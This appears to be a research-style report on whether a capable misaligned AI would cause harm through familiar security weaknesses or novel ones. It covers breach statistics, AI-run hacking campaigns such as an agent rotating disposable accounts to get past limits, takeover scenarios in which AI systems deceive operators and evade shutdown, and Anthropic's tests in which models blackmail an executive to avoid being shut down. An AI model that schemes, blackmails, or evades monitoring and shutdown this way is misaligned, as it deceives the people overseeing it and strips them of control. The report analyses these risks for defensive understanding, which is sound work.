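# Would a capable misaligned AI use familiar weaknesses or find new ones?

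## What makes a failure path mundane or novel?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much AI safety research is about how such aims could arise and how to prevent them. A separate question is how a capable AI system that had such aims would do harm. The answer matters to hospitals, banks and AI laboratories because they cannot guard everything and must decide what to guard first.

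The systems at issue are mostly agents, which are AI models that act through tools over many steps with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for someone to read, an agent can open files, run programs, send email and set other agents to work. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber says an agent is usually given a goal, a set of tools and some level of access. He adds that it does not reliably grasp the limits a human employee would take for granted.

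A failure path is the sequence of steps by which a system's safeguards fail and harm follows. A mundane path uses only familiar weaknesses, such as weak passwords, misconfiguration, excess permissions or misplaced trust. For example, an agent might find a password in a shared document, use it to log in to a payroll system and redirect the payments. A novel path has at least one step that the defenders had not anticipated.

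People who expect a misaligned AI to take mundane paths argue that the world is full of well-known weaknesses that nobody has fixed, and that these are easy to exploit and effective. Companies also deliberately give their AI systems a great deal of access. On this view, a system clever enough to do serious harm would see that it doesn't need to invent new methods.

People who expect novel paths argue that defenders guard only the routes they have thought of. An AI that searches more widely than the defenders, or understands their systems better, will find other routes that are unguarded. On this view, the path that leads to disaster is probably not on any checklist.

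Both arguments sound plausible, and they may conflict less than they seem to. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "novel" to mean different things.

### Four degrees of novelty

A burglar who gets into an office building with the spare key under the doormat has used a known weakness. In software, a known weakness might be a device that still has its factory password, or a program whose owner never installed the fix. Such weaknesses stay useful for a long time. *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, from Estonia's state cybersecurity agency, RIA, reports that attackers in 2025 were still exploiting unpatched flaws that had been publicly known for years.

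Now suppose he discovers that one make of padlock opens with a strip of metal, as several other makes did before it. That is a new instance, meaning a previously unknown flaw of a kind that is already understood. A new class is a kind of flaw that nobody had described before. For example, if people have always guarded their keys against theft, and somebody shows that a key can be copied from a photograph, every key that has been carried in plain view becomes a security risk at once.

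The last case is an unforeseen use, a feature working as designed but used for a purpose its designers did not consider. The building's fire alarm releases the electronic locks so that people can escape, and the burglar sets it off to get in. Nothing in the building is broken, so there is no obvious repair.

The *CWE Glossary*, part of a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE, defines a weakness as a type of condition that can give rise to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw in an actual component. By these definitions, a new instance is a new vulnerability and a new class is a new weakness.

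The number of catalogued weaknesses grows far more slowly than the number of individual vulnerabilities. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses in the catalogue as of 28 October 2026, 16 of them added in that release. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset of publicly reported flaws, shows 17,004 individual vulnerabilities published in October 2026 alone. The figures cover different periods, and Epoch AI counts flaws by date of publication rather than discovery, but the gap is about a thousandfold and would probably remain large after adjusting for this. Many of the individual flaws are of very old types. The Stack reports that over 8,000 of the 48,185 published in 2025 were cross-site scripting bugs, a type programmers have known about for decades, which lets an attacker run code in the browsers of other people visiting a website.

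Even 16 is probably too high a count of new classes. One addition concerns chips whose finished design behaves differently from the simulation engineers tested. MITRE presents the entry as filling a gap in the catalogue's coverage, and the date a catalogue lists a problem is weak evidence of when engineers first ran into it.

Prompt injection is a better candidate for a new class. Someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. On 19 November, MITRE (2024) announced one new AI-related weakness, which appears in its list of changes as "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Older injection flaws also come from a failure to neutralize input. In SQL injection, for example, text that a visitor types into a form becomes part of a database command. It is therefore unclear whether prompt injection is a new class or another form of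 injection.

Whether a failure path is mundane or novel depends on how narrowly the categories are drawn. In MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, almost nothing is new at the level of the broadest entries, such as "Incorrect Calculation", but new entries appear regularly at the most specific level, where they name a particular language or technology. A workable test is whether the defences against the older kind of weakness would have stopped the newer one. Programmers can defend a database against injection by marking which text is command and which is data. A language model takes in both as one stream of text, so that defence does not carry over, which is a fair reason to call prompt injection a new class. Someone using broader categories could still group it with older injection attacks without making a factual error.

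### Why a zero-day is usually not a new class

The term "zero-day" causes the most confusion here. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker when somebody first exploits it, but it can be a kind of flaw that has existed since the early days of computing. The glossary entry for *zero day attack* from NIST, the American standards agency, requires only that the vulnerability be previously unknown. News reports nevertheless often treat a zero-day as proof that the attacker did something unheard of.

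In practice, a new flaw is usually of an old kind. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for studying zero-days, reviewed the 58 that defenders had caught attackers using in 2021 and reported that only two stood out as novel (Stone 2022, *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*). Thirty-nine were memory corruption bugs, in which a program mishandles its own memory in a way an attacker can exploit. These bugs have been the standard way to attack software for decades.

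Other years look similar. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that 6 of 24 zero-days were closely related to publicly known flaws, and that for some of them an attacker had to change only a line or two of code. In 2022, more than 40% of zero-days were variants, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*. For 2025, the most recent full year, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 zero-days and summed them up as "known, yet prolific" problems, about 35% of them in memory safety.

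The two exceptions of 2021, both part of a single operation against iPhones, show that an attack can be novel in one part and familiar in another. The first began with a textbook mistake, a number too large for the space reserved for it, but the attackers exploited it in a new way. They built a small working computer out of the logical operations of an image format and ran the rest of their attack on it, which impressed Stone. The second broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to contain a compromised program, using only logic errors, something Stone had rarely seen.

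Unforeseen use does not fit neatly into these counts. Charrier and colleagues' closest category is logic and design flaws, where the software is "behaving as designed", so its maker has trouble noticing anything wrong. In those cases the design itself is insecure, whereas the fire alarm that unlocks the doors is a good design, and the problem is someone's purpose in setting it off.

### New to the world, or new to the defenders?

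A company may still have a server that an employee set up years ago before leaving. The server runs a program with a well-known flaw that has long since been fixed everywhere else, and nobody at the company remembers that the machine exists. An attack through it would surprise the people responsible for the network but not security researchers.

The path across this server counts as mundane because defenders everywhere understand each kind of step in it, even though this company lacks coverage against them. The test should be strict, because if surprising the defenders were enough to make a path novel, every successful attack would count as novel.

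Real cases of this sort are common. One of the Android "zero-days" in Stone's collection had come up on a Linux developers' mailing list in September 2016. Someone wrote a fix, but nobody submitted it, and the flaw stayed open until 2021. Google (2023) describes a more regular version, in which a component's maker publishes a fix but the phone manufacturer is slow to pass it on. Until the fix arrives, the publicly known flaw works like a zero-day for the phone's owner.

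AI agents can be forgotten while they still have access to company systems, just as old servers can. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still held their credentials, and outsiders could have started about a quarter of these dormant agents. The figures cover only one firm's customers, and the true share of abandoned agents must be lower than 76% because some agents run only once a quarter. The firm's chief executive offers the believable explanation that nobody removes an unused agent because in most companies nobody owns it.

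### Software, people and permission

The steps so far have mostly gone through software. A path can also go through people, as when a forged message from the boss persuades a clerk to approve a transfer. It can also go through granted permission, which is access that people deliberately gave the AI to do its work. For example, an agent authorized to pay invoices can pay the wrong one without exploiting any flaw.

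The degrees of novelty apply to these routes as well. The forged message exploits a known weakness in people. An unforeseen use of granted permission could involve an agent that is allowed to pass tasks to a second agent, which works under its own credentials and sends back the result. Help Net Security notes that the first agent then receives output that depended on permissions it never held. The people who approved these permissions may have judged each one sensible without anyone considering what they allow in combination.

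Most serious failure paths have several steps, which can differ in how novel they are. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a software repository tool into a message board (an unforeseen use) and then exploited a zero-day in it (a new instance). According to OpenAI, the agents also used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed (a known weakness).

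A path like that is novel by the definition above, since one unanticipated step is enough. Longer paths are therefore more likely to count as novel, and a path with nine familiar steps and one new instance gets the same label as a path that rests on a new class. Anyone who claims that AI systems will take "novel paths" should therefore say which degree of novelty they mean. Even when a path counts as novel, defenders can stop it by blocking any one necessary step, and that step may well be a familiar one.

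### Tried first, succeeds, uncovered

Even when two people agree on the vocabulary and on every fact about an attack, they can keep arguing because they are answering different questions: which route an attacker tries first, which route succeeds, or which route the defenders have failed to cover. The burglar may try the door handle, find it locked, and use the fire alarm to get in, without using an open skylight that nobody has thought about.

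What an attacker tries first depends on its habits, its knowledge, and the effort and risk of each method. Whether the attempt succeeds also depends on the defences. Which routes are left uncovered depends on the defenders, and those gaps exist whether or not anyone attacks. If attackers favour easy, familiar methods, that helps us predict what they will try first, but we learn rather little from it about which routes are uncovered.

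Whether an attacker tries familiar weaknesses first depends partly on what it would lose if someone noticed the attempt. An attacker with little to lose can try every familiar weakness and turn to stranger routes only when those fail. If being noticed would do it serious harm, its first attempt may also be its last, so it has reason to start with whatever seems most likely to succeed unnoticed. That could be a familiar route that blends into ordinary work or an unfamiliar one that no alarm covers.

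| Distinction | Possible answers | How the answers come apart |
|---|---|---|
| How new is the step? | Known weakness, new instance, new class, unforeseen use | Most zero-days are new instances of old classes |
| New to whom? | The world, or the defenders of one system | An old flaw on a forgotten server surprises only its owner |
| What does the step pass through? | Software, people, granted permission | An agent deceives a clerk, then uses access it already had |
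| Which question is at issue? | Tried first, succeeds, uncovered | The burglar tries the door, gets in by the fire alarm and never notices the skylight |

Stone (2020) warned that Project Zero's list holds the exploits that defenders detected, which may differ a good deal from the exploits that attackers used. Two years later, she suggested that the same patterns may keep appearing because defenders know how to detect them. She still read public security research as showing that attackers succeed with known kinds of flaw most of the time, though she would have expected a few more surprises among the 58 zero-days. Charrier and colleagues point to routers and similar devices at the edge of a network as one place where surprises could go undetected. Most of these devices cannot run the usual monitoring software, so the 14 zero-days found in them in 2025 are likely an undercount.

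## Why do human attackers prefer familiar weaknesses, and do their reasons apply to an AI?

People who expect a misaligned AI to use familiar weaknesses often point to human attackers, who have had decades to invent new ways into computers but still mostly use the old ones. How much we can infer about an AI from this depends on why they do it. If attackers use old weaknesses because they are the quickest way in, an AI would have the same reason to use them. But if attackers use them because they never learned to find new ones, we can't infer anything about what an AI with that skill would do.

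### How breaches begin

Two annual reports supply most of the figures in this debate. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly from the year ending in autumn 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorized, so it excludes attacks that only knock a website offline. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025.

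| How the attacker got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live or elaborate deception | 6% (invented stories, often by phone) | 11% (phone calls) |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% |

The rest of Mandiant's cases include footholds left by another attacker (10%), compromised websites and malicious advertisements (8%), insiders (6%) and suppliers (5%). The two columns are only roughly comparable, because Mandiant's percentages cover only the cases where investigators could work out how the attacker got in, and Verizon's ranking of entry routes leaves out breaches caused by mistakes or insider misuse.

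This was the first year software flaws led Verizon's ranking, and their share had risen from 20% a year earlier. Security Point Break (2026) notes that some of the fall in credential abuse is due to a change in method, because Verizon now counts attacks that use invented stories separately.

British figures are similar. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in its Annual Review 2026 that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These were flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and exploitation of remote services.

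The 88% may overstate how often attackers use familiar weaknesses, because the categories record the route an attacker took, and an attacker can exploit a new weakness through a familiar route. If somebody found an entirely new class of flaw and used it against a company's website, the NCSC would presumably file the incident under public-facing applications.

Mandiant's more informative data on individual flaws shows that the three its investigators met most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Two arose because the software failed to check users' identity or permissions, and the third because it trusted data it should not have. Both are old kinds of mistake, so these flaws were novel only in the weakest sense, as new instances of a known kind.

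They also did not stay new for long. Google's analysts found that at least four groups had probably exploited the SAP flaw before the company published a fix in April 2025, and six more groups exploited it afterwards.

Human attackers exploit familiar kinds of flaw, including newly discovered examples, and also use stolen passwords and trick employees. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 cases, concludes that exposure enabled most breaches and that preventable gaps played a material part in over 90% of breaches. The company sells prevention and judged what was preventable in hindsight, but its conclusion agrees with others' findings.

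### Why the familiar methods win

Five reasons explain most of this preference. Familiar weaknesses are plentiful and work well enough, and these two reasons would hold for any attacker because they depend on the targets. The other three concern the people attacking: expertise is scarce, research is expensive, and criminals need to be paid soon.

Many familiar weaknesses remain unfixed. The American government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. At outside suppliers, half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions were still there after almost eight months. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the rapid growth in the number of flaws, which makes it hard for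 companies to decide which to fix first. These weaknesses would be available to an AI attacker too.

Familiar weaknesses are also usually enough for what the attacker wants. Phyllis Lee of the Center for Internet Security, quoted by Help Net Security, says attackers prioritize "the most reliable paths to compromise". This reason would apply to an AI too, but whether a familiar weakness is enough depends on the target and the aim. A leaked password is enough to steal customer records from a retailer, but it may not be enough to escape a well-guarded AI laboratory or to stay unnoticed there for two years.

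Human attackers are short of expertise, so criminals divide the work. Some groups specialise in breaking in, often with malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and pass the access to groups that specialise in extortion. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). A capable AI could have all of this expertise itself and would not need to rely on other groups.

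Verizon has some evidence that attackers mostly use familiar methods even when AI makes expertise easier to get. The median attacker in its data on AI misuse had sought AI help with 15 documented techniques. Most of the malware and tools that attackers built with AI did things existing malware already did, with a median of 55 known examples performing the same function. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. But the people asking for help still had the other reasons to prefer familiar methods, so we can't infer from this what an AI would choose for itself.

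Finding new flaws is expensive because a search can take months and find nothing, and because defenders can fix a flaw once they see it in use. Criminals still pay for this research when the return is high enough. Mandiant links the Oracle campaign to a group it suspects is FIN11, which has repeatedly exploited a zero-day in widely used business software and then sent extortion demands to many victims within weeks. If one flaw gives access to dozens of companies, the research pays for itself. So at least some criminals avoid looking for new flaws because of the cost, and could look more often if it fell. The cost model later in this report addresses how far an AI would lower it.

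Finally, criminals want their money soon. The longer they wait, the more likely they are to lose access before anyone pays. Payment is also uncertain, since 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data refused to pay. In Mandiant's data, when attackers revealed the intrusion themselves, typically with a ransom note, the median time from break-in to discovery was seven days. An AI with no interest in money would not have this deadline, though it might have others, such as its planned replacement by a newer model.

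### State hackers and insiders

If haste and profit fully explained the preference for familiar weaknesses, state hackers should behave differently, because they have salaries, budgets and years to work.

In January 2016, Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, told the USENIX Enigma conference that states rely on zero-days much less than people imagine. He said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into a large network by routes that are easier, less risky and often more productive. He also said that his unit succeeded by taking the time to know a network better than the people who built and defended it.

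Joyce knew the subject as well as anyone, but he was an official choosing what to say in public, and an agency that holds zero-days has little reason to reveal how much it uses them. The talk is also ten years old.

More recent evidence partly supports him. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median intruder went unnoticed for 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases. Some stayed for more than a year, often by favouring legitimate credentials over custom malware and using the network's own administrative tools, so that their activity looked like ordinary work. Concealment is therefore a sixth reason to prefer familiar weaknesses, and it would apply to many misaligned AIs at least as strongly as to spies.

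Spies do use new flaws, however. In *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher (2026), Mandiant's head of consulting, describes espionage groups that target routers and other poorly monitored devices at the edge of a network. He reports that one such group exploited a zero-day in a Dell product, and that some groups then used the devices' own traffic-recording features to collect passwords. Those intruders needed a new flaw to get into poorly monitored devices, but could behave like ordinary users afterwards.

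Verizon's breakdown by industry also suggests that spies exploit software flaws more than thieves do. Espionage was a motive in 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, and attackers got in through software flaws in 34% and 38% of breaches in those industries. In finance and healthcare, espionage was a motive in only 3% and 2% of breaches, and attackers got in through software flaws in 22% and 20%. But these are only four industries, and factories may run more equipment that is hard to patch. The figures also do not separate new flaws from old ones.

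Patient, publicly funded attackers still use familiar methods, but they seem readier to put resources into finding a new instance of a familiar weakness when it helps them stay hidden. This is roughly what one would expect if human attackers choose familiar weaknesses by weighing resources against benefits, rather than because they lack imagination.

State hackers are still an imperfect stand-in for an AI. An intelligence agency that gets caught loses a tool, suffers some diplomatic embarrassment and tries again. An AI that gets caught may face retraining or deletion, and its developers may inspect all its other copies. But a state has to find and train each hacker, while an AI can be copied.

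Insiders also resemble an AI agent because they already have access. They accounted for 6% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 5%. Most were North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities and send their earnings to the regime. Once hired, they could log in with credentials their employer had issued. The median worker went undetected for 122 days, the same as the spies, and several lasted more than a year.

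Palo Alto Networks finds that state hackers increasingly rely on fake employment of this kind, which suggests that it works. But much of what the North Koreans wanted was the salary, which they could earn by doing the job and staying within their permissions. They are therefore weak evidence about how an insider who wanted something the job did not provide would behave.

The comparison with insiders also gets too little attention because Verizon's ranking of entry routes excludes insider misuse. A prediction of an AI agent's behavior based on that ranking would therefore rely only on data about how outsiders get in.

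### What happened when people gave attacks to AI agents

More direct evidence has been available since late 2025, when people began handing whole attacks to AI agents. Anthropic reported the best-known early case in November 2025. A group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude model to target about thirty organisations for espionage and got into a few of them. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes the AI as following a script while it mapped targets, exploited vulnerabilities, moved through networks and analysed what it found. The operation was new in how little of the work people did themselves, but Anthropic said that it relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security-testing tools.

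A year later, on 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's post concerns frameworks that coordinate AI agents to probe a network. These were built for authorized security testing, but attackers now run them on cheap open models. "None of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel," the agency wrote. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* says the agents were finding poorly protected interfaces between programs, default or leaked credentials, and misconfigured infrastructure.

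Attackers using these familiar methods took down some services and breached some systems, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had already said when he launched the Annual Review that an unprecedented rise in incidents may be coming, but not "because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

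This is good evidence that AI agents can do harm without novelty, but weaker evidence that they prefer to. A framework built for security testing leads its agents through the checks that testers normally run, so they find what testers normally find. The operators were also using cheap models against whatever targets were open. Their success shows that many systems are easy to break into, but it shows very little about how the agents would attack a well-defended one.

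There is already at least one exception. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a campaign against universities in East Asia that Amazon's threat researchers reported on 20 November. Some long attempts failed, but the researchers reported that in one case a previously unknown flaw was discovered and exploited. There is separate evidence on whether AI systems mostly find flaws of known kinds.

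Two other cases from that autumn could easily be mistaken for AI systems attacking on their own initiative, so it matters who started them. On 5 November Microsoft described an agent that went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting secrets from a cloud service in five minutes. The case shows how quickly an agent can exploit a familiar weakness, but Eurasia Review does not say who launched it, so it is not evidence of what an AI would do with aims of its own.

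The other target was Perplexity, an AI company, which an agent attacked for about two weeks in late October and early November. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that ran almost entirely by itself but worked for an unnamed operator, who wanted credentials that would give access to two of the newest AI models. Investigators found a server holding the campaign's files, along with evidence that related attacks had obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

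At Perplexity, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes and went through more than 40 disposable accounts, switching to a new one whenever it hit a limit. When the defences blocked a well-known trick, it tried other known disguises for the same trick, all of which failed. This behaviour is what one would expect from an attacker that loses almost nothing when it is noticed. A misaligned AI working inside the company that built it would have no disposable accounts to hide behind, and sending 48,000 requests in 13 minutes would very likely get it switched off.

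### The attacks nobody noticed

Stone cautions that Project Zero's list includes only what defenders detected, and the same limit applies to all these figures. Attackers may therefore be more inventive than they appear. This is the main objection to arguing from the human record, and the records give it some support.

In 2025, 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's cases discovered the intrusion themselves. Outsiders such as the police told another 34%, and the attackers told the other 14%. The first successful break-ins in the Oracle campaign were in August 2025, and the campaign was discovered after the attackers sent extortion emails in September. If they had only wanted to read the files, they might have continued for much longer.

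Even when an intrusion is discovered, investigators may be unable to tell how the attackers got in. Mandiant found that intruders using one stealthy piece of malware had been inside for 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. The percentages can leave out such cases because they cover only intrusions with an identified route. Mandiant's definition of an exploit also requires an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a flaw that nobody has diagnosed cannot be counted as one.

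Attacks that use familiar methods could be most of the attacks defenders detect but a minority of all attacks, if they are much easier to catch. Suppose defenders detect 90 familiar attacks and 10 unfamiliar ones. If they catch half of all familiar attacks and one in twenty unfamiliar ones, there were 180 familiar attacks and 200 unfamiliar ones. With a nine-to-one split among detected attacks, unfamiliar attacks are the majority only if familiar ones are more than nine times as likely to be caught.

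For ordinary crime, a gap that large seems unlikely. Ransomware is a partial check, because the attacker eventually announces the intrusion, however it began. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common starting point, at 30%, was a foothold left by another attacker, and those footholds often begin with something as ordinary as a fake browser update. If criminals were regularly using exotic methods, more of those methods should appear in these cases.

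The check doesn't work for spies, since they don't send ransom notes, and a ninefold gap is conceivable there. But the records undercount quiet attacks in general, and many of those use familiar methods. An intruder who logs in with a valid password and uses the standard tools, for example, is very hard to notice. Correcting for the missing cases would surely raise the share of patient attackers, but it might not raise the share of novel methods by much.

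The objection therefore most weakens predictions about an AI that has much to lose from being noticed. Among human attackers, the closest match to such an AI is the intruder who stayed for more than a year, and in those cases investigators often cannot tell how the intruder got in. The NCSC's agents were easy to detect, but the agency warned that this may not last if future frameworks "prioritise stealth". The objection also casts moderate doubt on any precise figure for how often attackers use familiar weaknesses. It does not weaken the claim that those weaknesses are enough to do serious harm, because thousands of recorded breaches establish that regardless of what went unrecorded.

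## Could trust and granted permissions be enough for a misaligned AI?

An AI agent working for a company already has inside access, as an employee does. It may hold passwords to the company's systems, write code that staff run without reading every line, and advise the people who make decisions. If the agent were misaligned, it could do a lot of harm just by misusing this access and trust. This argument for expecting familiar methods doesn't depend on comparing AI systems to criminals.

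An agent could rob its employer this way. Some AI safety researchers argue that familiar means could even be enough to make humanity permanently lose control of its future.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that the danger of AI takeover does not depend on AI having abilities far beyond any human's, though many accounts give it such abilities. He asks what would happen if AI systems were only about as capable as skilled people working remotely from a computer.

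He begins by assuming that AI systems are, for whatever reason, coordinating to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would do so to other essays.

His next premise is that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. If training takes about 10^30 calculations and running the system takes 10^14 per second, the computing power used in training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

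The copies could then multiply by doing well-paid work and using their earnings to rent more hardware. They could also research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

Karnofsky acknowledges that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off their servers. The systems would need somewhere to run without anyone shutting them down. They might use money, deception, threats or sincere promises to recruit people to rent servers and property for them. Since the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. The systems might instead deceive the company that runs them into thinking its servers are doing ordinary work.

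From this base, the AI systems would gather enough strength to overpower everyone else. Karnofsky suggests they might build huge amounts of military equipment, take over other people's computers, develop extremely powerful weapons, or do some combination of these.

Most of this path depends on people and the permissions they grant. Companies create the copies for profit, pay for their work, and may connect them to robots and weapons. But deceiving the company depends partly on security holes in its servers, and the final stage may involve weapons research. Karnofsky therefore makes a better case that superhuman intelligence is unnecessary than that every step would be familiar. The security holes would probably be of known kinds, since he expects reasonably competent people to find many of them. The weapons are harder to classify because he doesn't specify what they would be.

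The least supported premise is that the AI systems could coordinate. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that they could email each other, but hundreds of millions of copies would also have to agree on a plan and keep it secret. If a small fraction of them warned people, the plan might fail early. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents beforehand, but points out that revolutions can start suddenly despite warning signs, once enough people see a chance of winning.

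### Handing over control step by step

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slower path, and its first part involves no plot. Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and these can differ from what people want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints. The system could do this by preventing crime, but suppressing complaints and hiding the force's failures might be easier. People would correct such problems for a while, until the systems became too complex to understand. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

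In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Developers would not remove these systems by keeping the ones that perform well in training, because a system that seeks influence also has a reason to perform well. At first it would gain influence by being useful, for example by making money for its owners or giving sensible advice. It would stop cooperating only once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. The failure could also be quieter, with military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it.

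Christiano's scenario is more mundane than Karnofsky's, because at nearly every step people simply give more work to systems that seem to do it well. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did this work instead, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want.

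They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and whose citizens tend to have less say in politics. The obvious remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, its citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on them.

This argument doesn't require a misaligned AI, since each system could do exactly what its owner asked. But if people could lose control through ordinary delegation, a misaligned AI might only have to encourage them to delegate, or wait.

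However, a slow path gives people more chances to change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they openly or tacitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long recession or a serious accident could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and governments that resist delegating to AI will lose out to those that don't, and that economic power can buy political and cultural influence. Their oil-state example is decent evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less. It is much weaker evidence that the change would be permanent, because those governments still need human soldiers and officials.

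### How well can AI systems persuade people?

A misaligned AI with limited permissions could try to persuade someone to give it more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants.

In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

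| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results.

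The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this limit and about 12 with it. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, but their accuracy mattered little, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. An agent at work would normally have no such limit, and its colleagues may be used to receiving long documents from it.

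In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also offered the donation group a new £1 bonus and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

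The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. An engineer deciding whether to give an agent more access could lose their job over a mistake, and can ask colleagues for advice. The experiments are good evidence that AI systems can out-argue experts in a short text conversation, but only suggestive evidence that they could talk a careful employee into a serious mistake.

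### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments that tested what models would do with access they already had. The experiments placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model could read and send company email. It learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair.

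Many of the models threatened to expose him. VentureBeat reports that leading models used blackmail at rates between 65% and 96%. In other scenarios, models helped with corporate espionage. When the experimenters removed the threats to the models and to their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

The blackmail involved nothing new. The company had given the model access to email, the incriminating information was in messages it could read, and blackmail is an old crime. But Anthropic cautioned that it had set up the tests to limit the models' choices (Fortune, 2025). The results therefore show that a model may resort to blackmail when it has few other options, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do with more.

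Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, never blackmailing anyone, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The company attributes much of the improvement to training that explains why some actions are better than others. In one experiment, training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%.

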